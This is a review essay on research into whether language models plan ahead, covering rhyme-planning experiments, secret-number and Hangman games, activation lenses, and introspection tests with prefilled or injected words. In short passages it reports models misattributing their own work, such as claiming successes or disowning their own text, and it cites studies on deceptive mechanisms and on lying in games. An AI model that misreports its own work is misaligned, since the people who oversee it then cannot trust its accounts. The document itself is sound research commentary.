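The same model planned on some programming tasks and improvised on others. The researchers took 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned version, which had extra training to follow requests, had solved. They could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed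 that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and never wrote the rule.

The base model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for two continuations of a formula and followed the wrong one. Suppressing the features for that continuation restored the correct formula. The researchers infer that instruction tuning mostly helps the model select among plans that the base model already forms.

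Some of these classifications look doubtful, though. The task with the formula asks for the n-th tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the researchers trace the plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" comes before the phrase that says what to find. Since information flows only forward, nothing the model computed at that word could concern tetrahedral numbers. The feature probably matters for some other reason, and disturbing it leads the model to write a program without a "2". Precursor influence can't rule this out, because changing an early token usually changes much of what follows. This problem affects the couplet result less, because the test found no plan there, though it could only have found one for which the autoencoders have a feature.

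### Forward and backward planning in 23 open models

Transcoders and autoencoders take a lot of compute to train. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses neither, which made it possible to test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The paper splits planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model forms an early representation of a later word or one of its properties, such as its rhyme. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose the words that come before that later word.

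They worked with ten rhyme families, such as words in "-ight", and 105 first lines for each. To steer a model from one family to another, they averaged its activations at one position over 85 lines of each family, and used the difference between the averages,

$$s_{1\to 2}=1.5\,(\bar{x}_2-\bar{x}_1).$$

They added this vector at the same position while the model read a new first line, then let the model write the second. They measured forward planning by counting how many second lines ended with a word from the target family.

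To measure backward planning, they took a finished second line, removed its last word and the entire first line, and had the model supply the missing word. For example, one model had followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the need for a rhyme shaped that line, the model should complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with an "-ick" word more often than it does lines written for other rhymes.

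All 23 models scored above chance on this measure. Steering at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in every model, usually about as often as the model rhymed at all. Fragments of the steered lines also led to the new rhyme about as often as fragments of ordinary lines led to the old one. In Gemma2 9B, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the original after the first two words. In a second task, steering all 23 models towards a different answer to a question, such as "heart" instead of "eye", shifted the article before the answer from "an" towards "a". Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, though weaker in smaller models.

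That holds under their definitions, but the one for forward planning is quite easy to meet. Steering the last word of the first line changes what the model has to rhyme with. Replacing "brick" with "pain" in the prompt would do much the same, without showing whether the model had chosen an ending. The backward measure is better evidence, because a line that a model improvised without regard to its ending shouldn't lean towards any rhyme. But a model that improvises could still score above chance by ending the line wherever a rhyming word happens to fit.

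Hanna and Ameisen used a harder test on Qwen-3 models, checking whether the earlier words in a line make its rhyme easier to reach. They too could redirect the rhyme by changing features at the end of the first line. In the larger models, about 40% of second lines then ended in the new rhyme, while about 60% rhymed without this steering. Next, they removed the last word from the original line and the steered one, and had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme equally often from both, so although steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, those changes had no measurable effect on reaching the rhyme.

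Tracing the features involved showed little sign of planning for most of the second line. Near its end, features that respond to the approaching end of a line make the model attend back to the first line and fetch the rhyme sound. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word was active earlier, often in a set phrase such as "in the night". Steering with such features in ordinary prose sometimes made the model write a whole phrase to fit the word, and larger models did so more often.

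The two sets of results are compatible if the earlier words are slightly biased towards the rhyme but the model doesn't depend on that bias. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, so even a slight bias shows up. Hanna and Ameisen leave it in and keep steering, so the model can find a rhyme whatever it has already written in the second line. Similarly, a representation of the coming noun can shift the odds of "a" or "an" without determining the choice. Without steering, the smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a" in Hanna and Ameisen's version of the task, and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" where the noun required it.

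### Where the models use the rhyme

In Haiku, the newline was the position that mattered. Ma and Rui patched that position in 14 open models, and only Gemma-3-27B substantially changed its rhyme. The figures below are for patching all layers at once. They show how often the second line took on the rhyme of the other prompt in a pair, such as one ending in "fear" instead of "fright".

| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the newline |
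|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the ten smaller models got above 7% at the newline. In the Gemma-3 family, the probe's advantage at the newline over the next position rose steadily with size, from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest, while the effect of patching stayed at about zero in all but the largest model. Ma and Rui suggest this could happen if the newline attends strongly to the rhyming word, because its activations would then contain the rhyme whether or not anything later reads it from there.

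In Gemma-3-27B, the newline after the first line comes to carry information about the rhyme. Patching the first line's last word redirects the rhyme in the early layers but largely stops working around layer 30, just as patching the newline begins to work. The newline effect peaks at 63% in layer 33. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads that read the rhyming word from the newline position. Patching only the information these heads carried redirected the rhyme 57% of the time, which is 90% of the peak. The estimates rest on five pairs of prompts, and the peak rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. Patching shows that the model uses information inserted at the newline, but not that it relies on the newline to the same degree without intervention.

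Steering experiments support the same conclusion. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the newline only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, the second of which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B depends on the rhyming word throughout, while Gemma2 9B, with about an eighth as many parameters, also uses the newline. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads account for most of the steering effect. They attend to both the rhyming word and the newline from every token of the second line, but the information they retrieve affects the output mainly towards the end.

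In the Gemma models, these experiments move a rhyme sound that the first line has already fixed, so copying it to the newline involves no choice. The evidence that a model chooses a particular word, such as "rabbit" over "habit", is stronger for Haiku, because its newline features represent particular endings and different endings produced different lines.

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) reported that much smaller models commit to a rhyme early and that no later layer corrects the decision. According to a note added in July 2026, the effective position in these experiments was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyming word, and the newline had no effect. "Early" here means in an early layer, and a decision that the model carries out in the very next word is not a commitment to do something later.

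Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) then tested the newline in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, the model had to write the whole last line of a poem, and Jacopin injected a word at the newline before it. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends on the rhyme the poem called for. In Haiku, an injected word appeared at the end of a line that suited it. That difference is hard to explain unless Haiku's features do more than influence the next token.

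The same experiment shows how easily the two could be confused. Jacopin found 38 lines ending in the injected word's rhyme family under steering and 21 without it. But many of the 38 repeated "around" or followed it with a word like "found". Among lines that did not contain the injected word, the count fell from 17 without steering to zero with it.

An injected feature might also be the wrong one, so Jacopin replaced all the activations at the newline with those from a second poem, which differed only in the last word of the third line, the word the fourth line had to rhyme with. The fourth line rhymed with the second poem's word in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the swap, a difference small enough to be chance. The activations did differ between the poems, so the newline held some trace of the word, but the model did not use it for the rhyme. Jacopin ran this last test on only one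 model and treats the results as a limit on where the Haiku finding applies, since Haiku is far larger.

### Means and ends within a line

Of the roles Bratman gives to intentions, these experiments bear most directly on the means-end role. A traveller who intends to fly looks for a cab, and in Haiku the state that leads to "rabbit" also leads to "like a". Lindsey and colleagues established this small case of an end shaping its means by intervening in the model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model used "habit" instead, adjusted the phrase before it and kept the rhyme, much as a traveller who finds no cabs takes the bus. The comparison is a little generous, because "habit" was already active as an alternative, and the model needs no stored intention to keep rhyming while the request for a couplet and the words "grab it" stay in the context.

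An intention should also last when something gets in the way, but reliable rhyming is not by itself evidence that a choice has lasted through the line. When Gemma 2 2B was forced to begin with "Around", it still ended 188 of 720 lines on the expected rhyme, compared with 220 without the forced word. Yet the patching results are evidence against a stored rhyme at the newline in that model. Presumably it retrieves the sound from the earlier line when it has to produce the rhyme.

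It is less clear whether Haiku holds on to "rabbit" as it writes the line. Both "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the newline, which on one view makes them biases rather than a commitment. Once the model has written "like a starving", "habit" hardly fits, so the written words may have settled the ending, with the features only influencing the choice of those words. Replacing "like a" with a phrase that suits "habit" would show whether the model still steers the line to "rabbit", switches to "habit", or produces something clumsy. Suppressing a feature at the newline can't answer this, because it removes the state before the line begins and doesn't test how the model responds when the words already written favor a different ending.

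The span is also short. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the newline, and the poem's form determines its position. In a proof by induction, the model must still work out the content of several steps, and no single word marks success. A plan for the proof would have to be partial, with the model filling in details as it writes, and a couplet is too short for much of that. A longer answer also gives the model more of its own text to read, which could strengthen a plan or make a stored one unnecessary.

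A model that plans its rhymes may not plan other things in the same way. The attention heads that carry information about the rhyme in Gemma2 9B contribute little when it answers questions, and Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 uses different mechanisms for choosing articles and for writing couplets. They suspect that models learn to plan task by task, starting where planning most improves their predictions in training.

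## Being asked to think of an item and name it later

A model writing a couplet can recover the rhyme at any point by looking back at the first line, but it can't recover a secret object that way in a guessing game. A person playing twenty questions picks one of many suitable objects, keeps it secret and answers every question about that object. This is a small future-directed intention. If she forgets the object, she can't work out from the conversation which of the remaining candidates it was. For a language model to play this way, its choice would have to be stored somewhere other than the visible text.

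### The twenty-questions argument

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued that the chatbots of the time never picked an object when asked to think of one. On their account, a chatbot makes up answers that fit its earlier ones, and every object consistent with the answers so far remains possible, or "in superposition". Their evidence comes from regenerating a chatbot's last reply.

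Suppose a model playing a guessing game announces that it has thought of something. The player learns that the object is not alive, fits in a pocket and is made of metal, then gives up and asks what it was. The model answers "a key". The player regenerates the reply and gets "a coin", then "a key" again, then "a paper clip", all of which fit the description. The text before the reveal was the same each time, so the activations were the same too, and only the random draw of the final words differed. The model's computation when it announced its choice therefore did not settle on a key rather than a coin.

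Four identical answers would not prove that the model had chosen a key at the start, because it might work out each time, from the same three clues, that a key fits best. A wide spread of answers would count against an earlier choice, but one "coin" in a hundred tries would not prove much, since sampling can pick an unlikely word even when another is much more likely.

"Thinking of" an object covers several things that can occur separately. A model chooses an item if, when asked to think of one, it favours one candidate strongly enough to settle on it. It keeps the item if its later answers depend on that choice. It may also do neither, and just be disposed to produce a suitable item when someone asks for one. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) compares this last case to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version" of Twenty Questions, where the object emerges from the questions.

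### Secret numbers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned the regeneration argument into a measurement. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and supplied a fixed reply announcing that the model had done so. Then, in separate copies of the conversation, they asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times each. If the model has one number x in mind and answers truthfully, its probabilities of saying "yes" must add up to one:

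$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{yes}\mid i)=\sum_{x=1}^{10}P(x)=1.$$

The sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the models, which denied nearly every number. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were in effect estimating whether a guess was right, and any single guess out of ten is probably wrong. The sum was close to one for a few models, including Llama 3.1 8B at 0.98 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085.

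Even a sum of one does not show that a model has a number in mind. GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 about 60% of the time, to 6 about 20% and to 8 about 12%. Its state before the question was the same in every trial, so if it had one number in mind, it should have said "yes" to that number almost always and to the others almost never. The total also changed with the range, so GPT-4o's good score with ten numbers looks like an accident. The total was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from, meaning it accepted more than two of the three on average, and 0.08 with twenty.

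*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested whether models choose an item and then lose it, using two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When told to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE", the models later gave answers spread across all ten. When the prompt instead told them that their secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov let the models sample a choice and left it in the conversation, their later preference matched it about 99% of the time. These models can therefore keep an item that appears in the text, but in the "DONE" version they had made no particular choice to lose. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for cases where researchers mistake a later answer for a report of an earlier choice.

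Choosing a secret number is an unusual task because no reason favours one number over another. The number game therefore can't support Huang and colleagues' general conclusion that models work out their answers after the fact and do not plan ahead. In the odd-numbers proof, the question might favour induction strongly enough for the model to choose it every time. A choice like that needs no random draw, so a model could make it without writing anything.

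### Consistent answers without a secret

Other tests check for contradictions. In the twenty-questions task in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a model loses as soon as one of its answers conflicts with an earlier one. But a model can pass this kind of test without having chosen an item.

Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, show why with the game Bulls and Cows. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct but in the wrong place. Let f(s, g) be the score that guess g earns against number s, and let C be the set of numbers that fit every answer so far. Now imagine a host with no number at all, who on each turn draws a fresh member of C at random and scores the guess against it. The probability that this host gives the answer r is

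$$P(r)=\frac{|\{s\in C: f(s,g)=r\}|}{|C|}.$$

If a host draws one number at random before the game, that number is equally likely to be any member of C given the answers so far, so she gives r with the same probability as the improvising host. Each sequence of answers therefore has the same probability with either host, and no player can tell the two apart. In simulations, games with either host lasted 5.92 guesses on average. The improvising host behaves as Shanahan and colleagues say a chatbot does. She also resembles the traveller who works out again each morning that Sunday is the best day to fly.

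To stay consistent, the improvising host has to account correctly for the earlier answers on every turn. In the simulations, a host that did so on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

ChatGPT's voice mode did much worse. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with it in Turkish in November 2026, using a program to choose the guesses and check the answers. Each time, ChatGPT said it had picked a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. The program guessed it, and ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT gave a number in four games, each time contradicting at least four of its own answers, and in the other game it said it had forgotten.

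Five games is a small sample, but the results suggest that Shanahan and colleagues' account overstates how consistent this system is. The simulated host that best matched it respects earlier answers on only about 30% of turns.

Contradictions don't prove that a model has no item in mind, because it could have one and still make mistakes about it. Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that such mistakes are common. GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It finished without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. When the researchers told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, the figure rose to only 27.5%. They take the rise as confirmation that the main problem is the missing object, but almost three quarters of the games still ended in contradiction, so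 most of the failures would probably have happened even if GPT-4o had had an object in mind.

### Writing the item in private reasoning

Shanahan and colleagues noted that the problem is easy to fix by letting the model record its object in a monologue hidden from the user. Reasoning models now write a chain of thought before each reply, but many chat systems don't give the model that reasoning on later turns.

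Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, compared discarding this reasoning with keeping it. They had four open models host Hangman and copied the conversation several times after four turns. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked about five words that fit the board, including the revealed one. To pass, the model had to confirm the revealed word and reject the rest. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness. The table shows how often each model passed, out of 50 runs.

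| Model | Hangman, reasoning discarded | Hangman, reasoning kept | Illness, reasoning discarded | Illness, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

A private note, typically under 100 tokens long, was enough for Qwen3 235B to pass every Hangman run. The models did not need all of their earlier reasoning. Without any record, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several different words, while GPT-OSS 20B tended to deny every one.

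In an informal test, Gemini 3 chose "GALAXY" as the secret word, according to the displayed summary of its reasoning. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the next summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered that there was no A. Gemini behaved as if it could no longer read its earlier choice. It did not reconsider that choice, so the change was not a revision in Bratman's sense.

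A written item does not show when the model chose it, either. In another of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the model thinks of four numbers and follows instructions to copy, move and discard them. The instructions guarantee that the last number left matches one set aside earlier. Most models that answered directly got a match in under 6% of trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, got one in all 150. But the researchers had supplied the model's side of the conversation up to the final question. R1 could have made up four numbers at that point and worked through all the steps, so its perfect score does not show that it had any numbers in mind before then.

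Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, removed this uncertainty by having models write down their chosen object in every reply. They then asked about each remaining candidate in a separate copy of the conversation. In games without threats or penalties, none of the three models ever denied every candidate. That measure is lenient, because a model that confirmed two objects would also pass.

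Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model restricted to the public conversation cannot both keep its secret open and answer consistently with a fixed one. Suppose two words fit the conversation so far but require different answers to the next guess. The model's probabilities for its next answer are the same whichever word is the secret, so it can't be right about both. The proof therefore rules out a model that hosts games with different secrets behind the same conversation, but not one that always plays "planet", the word GPT-OSS 120B most favoured when asked to reveal its secret. Such a model could answer every guess correctly without writing the word down. The low scores are evidence of how these models behave, but the proof doesn't show that they had to behave that way.

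The results also depend on whether a company's system carries the model's reasoning over to later turns. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default, and OpenAI lets developers pass it on.

Some of what a model computed from words can remain after the words are removed. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes models that summarize each finished stretch of reasoning, after which later tokens can no longer attend to the original. The model keeps the summary's cached activations, which it computed while it could still attend to the original. Recomputing them from the summaries alone lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, even though the visible text was the same. Such a model might therefore carry a secret item in its activations after losing access to the words that named it.

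### Reading the item just before the model names it

The games test only what a model says. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for unspoken items in the model's activations. The title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small part of its contents available to many processes at once.

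The researchers' main tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model is poised to say. They measured how a tiny change to an activation h at layer ℓ and position t affects the model's final-layer activations at that position and later ones, and averaged the effect over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

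The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix and converts the result into word scores, as the model does at its last layer. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation would, in an average context, make the model more likely to output now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to the current text, so the lens can pick up a word that the model is ready to output but never does.

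In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. At the colon right before the name, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model wrote "Soccer". When they swapped the lens's direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model wrote "Rugby". They repeated this across 14 categories, always swapping in an item outside the model's ten likeliest answers. The new item rose into the top five in 88% of trials.

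The researchers also tested whether changing other parts of the activations would have the same effect. They split the model's full representation of each concept into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. Swapping only the lens part put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials. Swapping only the remainder did so in 5%, even though the remainder accounts for about 93% of the variance. When they also prevented the remainder from changing the relevant lens directions later on, the rate fell to zero. The name the model gives therefore depends heavily on a small part of its activations that can be read with the lens.

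But this doesn't show that the model chose soccer when the researchers asked it to think of a sport. The lens reading comes from the colon, one step before the answer, where the lens should rank "Soccer" highly for any model about to write it. The researchers made the swap at every token position, so the result doesn't show whether an early choice or a late one mattered. In the carrot couplet, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues changed one position at a time and found that only the newline mattered. A similar test here would swap the sport only at the words that ask the model to think of one. The lens's ranking of the candidates at the colon also closely follows their order by output probability, as we would expect if the model were disposed to name some sport and soccer happened to be the most likely.

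In another experiment, the model did name an item some time after it was introduced. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to name any thought it detected. While the model read this message, they activated the lens direction for "lightning". The model named lightning at the right point in its reply and didn't mention it earlier. An item can therefore stay in the activations unspoken until the model has a reason to report it, although here the researchers chose the item.

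### Holding a concept in mind while copying

The same researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first at a range of layers, with "lemon" sometimes near the top. In the last few layers, the top result was instead the rest of "crookedly", which the model was about to write. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". So the model had concepts and even intermediate results active that were unrelated to the words it was writing.

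Across many trials, the target concept almost never appeared when models received no instruction about it. When they were told to think about the concept, it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and usually more often in larger models. It appeared less often when they were told to ignore it, but still more often than with no instruction.

It is less clear that the model was keeping anything in mind. The instruction stayed in its context throughout, so it could have brought the idea up again at every token by returning to the words "citrus fruits". The researchers also found that merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so the activation alone doesn't show that the model had decided to think about citrus fruits.

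It is also not clear that the model had chosen a fruit, since the instruction left that open and both "orange" and "lemon" appeared. One could test this by replacing "orange" with "lemon" early in the copied sentence, leaving the later activations alone, and asking at the end which fruit the model had in mind. If it reliably said "lemon", the early item would have lasted through the sentence and determined the answer. If it still said "orange", it may have gone back to the instruction and picked a likely fruit.

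## Asking a model whether it meant what it said

Someone who says "Tuesday" when she meant to say "Thursday" can usually tell it was a slip, because she remembers what she was about to say. In the guessing games, researchers asked models about items the models had not yet named. Researchers can also ask a model about a word already in its reply, and check whether the answer depends on something the model computed before that word appeared.

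### A word the model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude models whether they had meant a reply. The model reads a sentence, such as "The train arrived precisely on schedule", and must reply at once with the word it thinks of. Lindsey prefills the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually answer that it was an accident.

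Lindsey then tried to change this answer by steering. To get a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Lindsey added this direction only at the tokens of the sentence. The conversation's text stayed the same, but the model said more often that it had meant to say "bread".

The experiment used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a prefilled word. Lindsey measured the "apology rate", the share of trials in which the model disowned the word, with Claude Sonnet 4 judging the answers. In Claude Opus 4.1, injecting the matching concept lowered this rate below two baselines, one with no injection and one with a random other concept injected at the same tokens. The effect therefore depended on which concept was injected, not just on the disturbance from injecting one. Injecting the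 matching concept later, while the model read the question about its reply, had no similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the word. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had garbled what it read.

The injection worked only in a range of layers, and best slightly over halfway through the model. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drops in apologies, though many other Claude models showed smaller ones. The smaller drops are weak evidence because the comparison uses each model's best combination of layer and injection strength. With 50 trials per combination, the best of many combinations will often show a small drop by chance.

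### Recomputing or consulting an earlier state

A model could reach its verdict in two ways. It could reread the sentence, work out what it would have said, and find that "bread" is unlikely. Or it could consult what it had computed just before the word, including its prediction of the next token. Lindsey calls this prediction the model's "intention", since the words of a reply are normally sampled from such predictions, and notes that methods between these two are also possible.

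The human brain seems to keep a record of the second kind. According to *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), the brain sends a copy of each motor command to other regions as a record of the intended action and its expected consequences. Researchers think this record helps people tell their own actions from outside events, and they have linked disruptions of it to the disturbed sense of agency in schizophrenia. A language model has the information for a similar check, because its cache keeps the activations from just before each word. The model could use this information even without a prefill, because random sampling sometimes picks a word to which it gave a low probability.

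The results are evidence that the model doesn't recompute its answer from the words alone. The words were the same with and without the injection, so a model that used only the words would have disowned "bread" equally often in both cases.

But a model that recomputes its answer also reads the sentence through stored activations, which contain "bread" after the injection. If it worked out again which word the sentence brings to mind, it might well arrive at "bread". In a related experiment with the same kind of injection, Opus 4.1 could name the injected concept when asked what the sentence made it think of. The drop in apologies therefore doesn't show whether the model consulted an earlier prediction or made a new one from the altered activations.

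Neither account easily explains the difference between layers. Opus 4.1 was best at naming the injected concept while still copying the sentence when the injection was about two thirds of the way through the model, but injecting there had no effect on apologies. Yet a model disposed to say "bread" should accept the word whether it consults its earlier prediction or makes a new one. Perhaps the concept enters too late in the model for the computation behind the verdict to use it. Lindsey infers that the model uses different mechanisms to name its "thoughts" and to check its words against them, and suggests that the checking is done by attention heads that compare the word in the reply with the word the model had predicted.

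A more direct test would leave the sentence alone and inject "bread" only at the last token before the reply, where the model predicts its next word. If the model then accepted "bread", recomputing from the sentence would be a much less likely explanation.

### From the next word to a whole topic

Even if Opus 4.1 does consult an earlier prediction, that prediction was about the very next word, so there were no intermediate steps for it to guide or obstacles that could have disrupted it. The state lasts long enough to affect a later verdict, but it is a record of what the model was about to do, much as a person can remember which word she was about to say without having been committed to saying it.

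In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) studied longer answers, mainly from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They paired open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as describing haggis. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight open requests. In every category, the instruct model concentrated on fewer topics than the base model, which had not been trained to act as an assistant. The instruct model had therefore narrowed down the topic before it started writing.

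They then prefilled the answer to the open request with an opening such as "Haggis is". Over roughly the next 300 tokens, the instruct model spread its probabilities more widely than when the same opening followed the request to describe haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern. So pushing the instruct model off its favoured topic affected its predictions well beyond the next word. But one would expect a commitment that resists interference to steer the response back to the topic, which is different from making the model less certain.

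In another experiment, the model had to answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. The researchers replaced the cached entries for the user's request with those from the paired request and left the activations for the answer unchanged. When the model had freely chosen a food, patching in the request for haggis could make it report a prefill that hadn't happened. This worked in all eight categories for at least one timing of the patch.

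Patching could also make the model less likely to report a prefill. In the five categories where the model reliably noticed a short prefill, its probability of reporting one was between 0.56 and 0.99 without the patch. Patching in the matching request lowered it to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four. The patch could change the verdict even when Asvin G. and Lindsey applied it just as the model began to assess its answer. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with the request when it needs a verdict, rather than storing a verdict as it reads the prefill. The verdict also seems to be separate from the model's uncertainty. Asvin G. and Lindsey split the patch's effect into a part related to surprise and uncertainty and a remainder. The first part left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder reproduced the full effect.

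They describe the patched entries as the model's stored intent. But the entries from the haggis request also record that the user asked about haggis. A model that had stored no choice of topic, and used only the request, would still classify an answer about pizza as not its own. The patch changes both the request and any stored choice, much as steering the last word of a couplet's first line changes what the second line has to rhyme with. An experiment could separate the two by swapping cached entries between open requests that name no food but lead the model to different favourites. If the swap still changed the verdict, a food named in the request could not be the explanation.

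### How far to trust the verdict

When Opus 4.1 accepts an injected word, it may also explain why the word came to mind. In one of Lindsey's examples, the model gives a plausible reason and stands by it. In the "bread" example, it starts to explain, recognizes that the explanation is bizarre, and backs away. Lindsey's measure does not count such a case as an apology. The concept was there only because Lindsey had injected it, so neither explanation can be right. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that people also invent explanations for their own behaviour. The model's yes or no may depend on an earlier state even when the reason it gives is made up.

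A related test on an open model found no effect. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma-3-27B a picture, prefilled its answer to a question about the main object, and asked whether it had intended that answer. The model accepted 97% of correct answers and rejected 99% of unrelated ones. Even when the researchers injected the unrelated object before the prefilled word, the model accepted that word in at most 1.3% of trials. They tried two layers, about 47% and 60% of the way through the model, one on either side of the depth that worked best in Opus 4.1.

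This is not a close replication, because the question had a right answer and Gemma could judge any answer by checking it against the picture, whatever it had been about to say. Asking for the first word that comes to mind leaves the model with less to check. Gemma's answers are consistent with it mainly checking the word against the picture, but the test doesn't establish what it relied on.

Other models seem to rely partly on cues in the text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) first found questions on which each model had a stable preference, such as between independent and blockbuster games. They then inserted text arguing for the other option and asked the model whether any of its earlier words had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged text it had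 written itself. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models called the text foreign.

On transcripts of programming work, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones as their own, while Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successes. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags added by the testing software as a sign that a message was not its own. A person might likewise judge from the handwriting whether she wrote an old letter, without remembering what she had meant to write.

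Some critics doubt that experiments with injected concepts show introspection. Singh and colleagues examined another of Lindsey's tests, in which a model must report whether a researcher has injected a thought. Opus 4.1 detected and named the thought in about 20% of trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, and four open models often reported an injection anyway. Those models seem to detect that something is unusual, but not that someone has changed their activations.

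The prefill verdict may be equally crude, because a mechanism can compare a word with an earlier prediction without representing that prediction as an intention. This objection weakens the claim that the model knows its own intentions more than the claim that it holds them across a response, since the prediction would still have lasted and affected the model's later output.

A comment on *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* suggests that injecting a concept may instead make a model inclined to talk about it, and that claiming to have meant "bread" is a good way to start talking about bread. If so, injecting "bread" after the prefill should also have led the model to claim it meant "bread", but it didn't.

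The results may also depend on the exact set-up. Lindsey used one prompt for the prefill experiment and acknowledges that models never encounter injected concepts in training. *Latent Introspection* found that adding a document about introspection to the prompt in the injected-thought test lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38% but helped Qwen-32B. Success on that test may not carry over to prefills. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* points out that training a model on one introspective task may give it attention heads that are useful only for that task. In Opus 4.1, the layers where injection is effective differ between the two tests, which fits this view.

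### An unspoken "but"

A model can also register a conflict with a prefill without being asked about it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low. When it had a clear preference, they prefilled its reply with the other option. Right after the prefilled choice, the Jacobian lens, which lists words the model is poised to say, strongly showed "BUT". The word was much weaker when the prefill was the preferred option, a factual error or a choice that did not fit a third person's views, and it was also much weaker in the base model.

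The model almost never raised this objection. It argued for the option it had not preferred in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. The model could reject a prefill, though. When the prefilled text contained a factual error or misstated a third person's preference, the model argued for it only 3% of the time, and otherwise nearly always corrected it or stopped.

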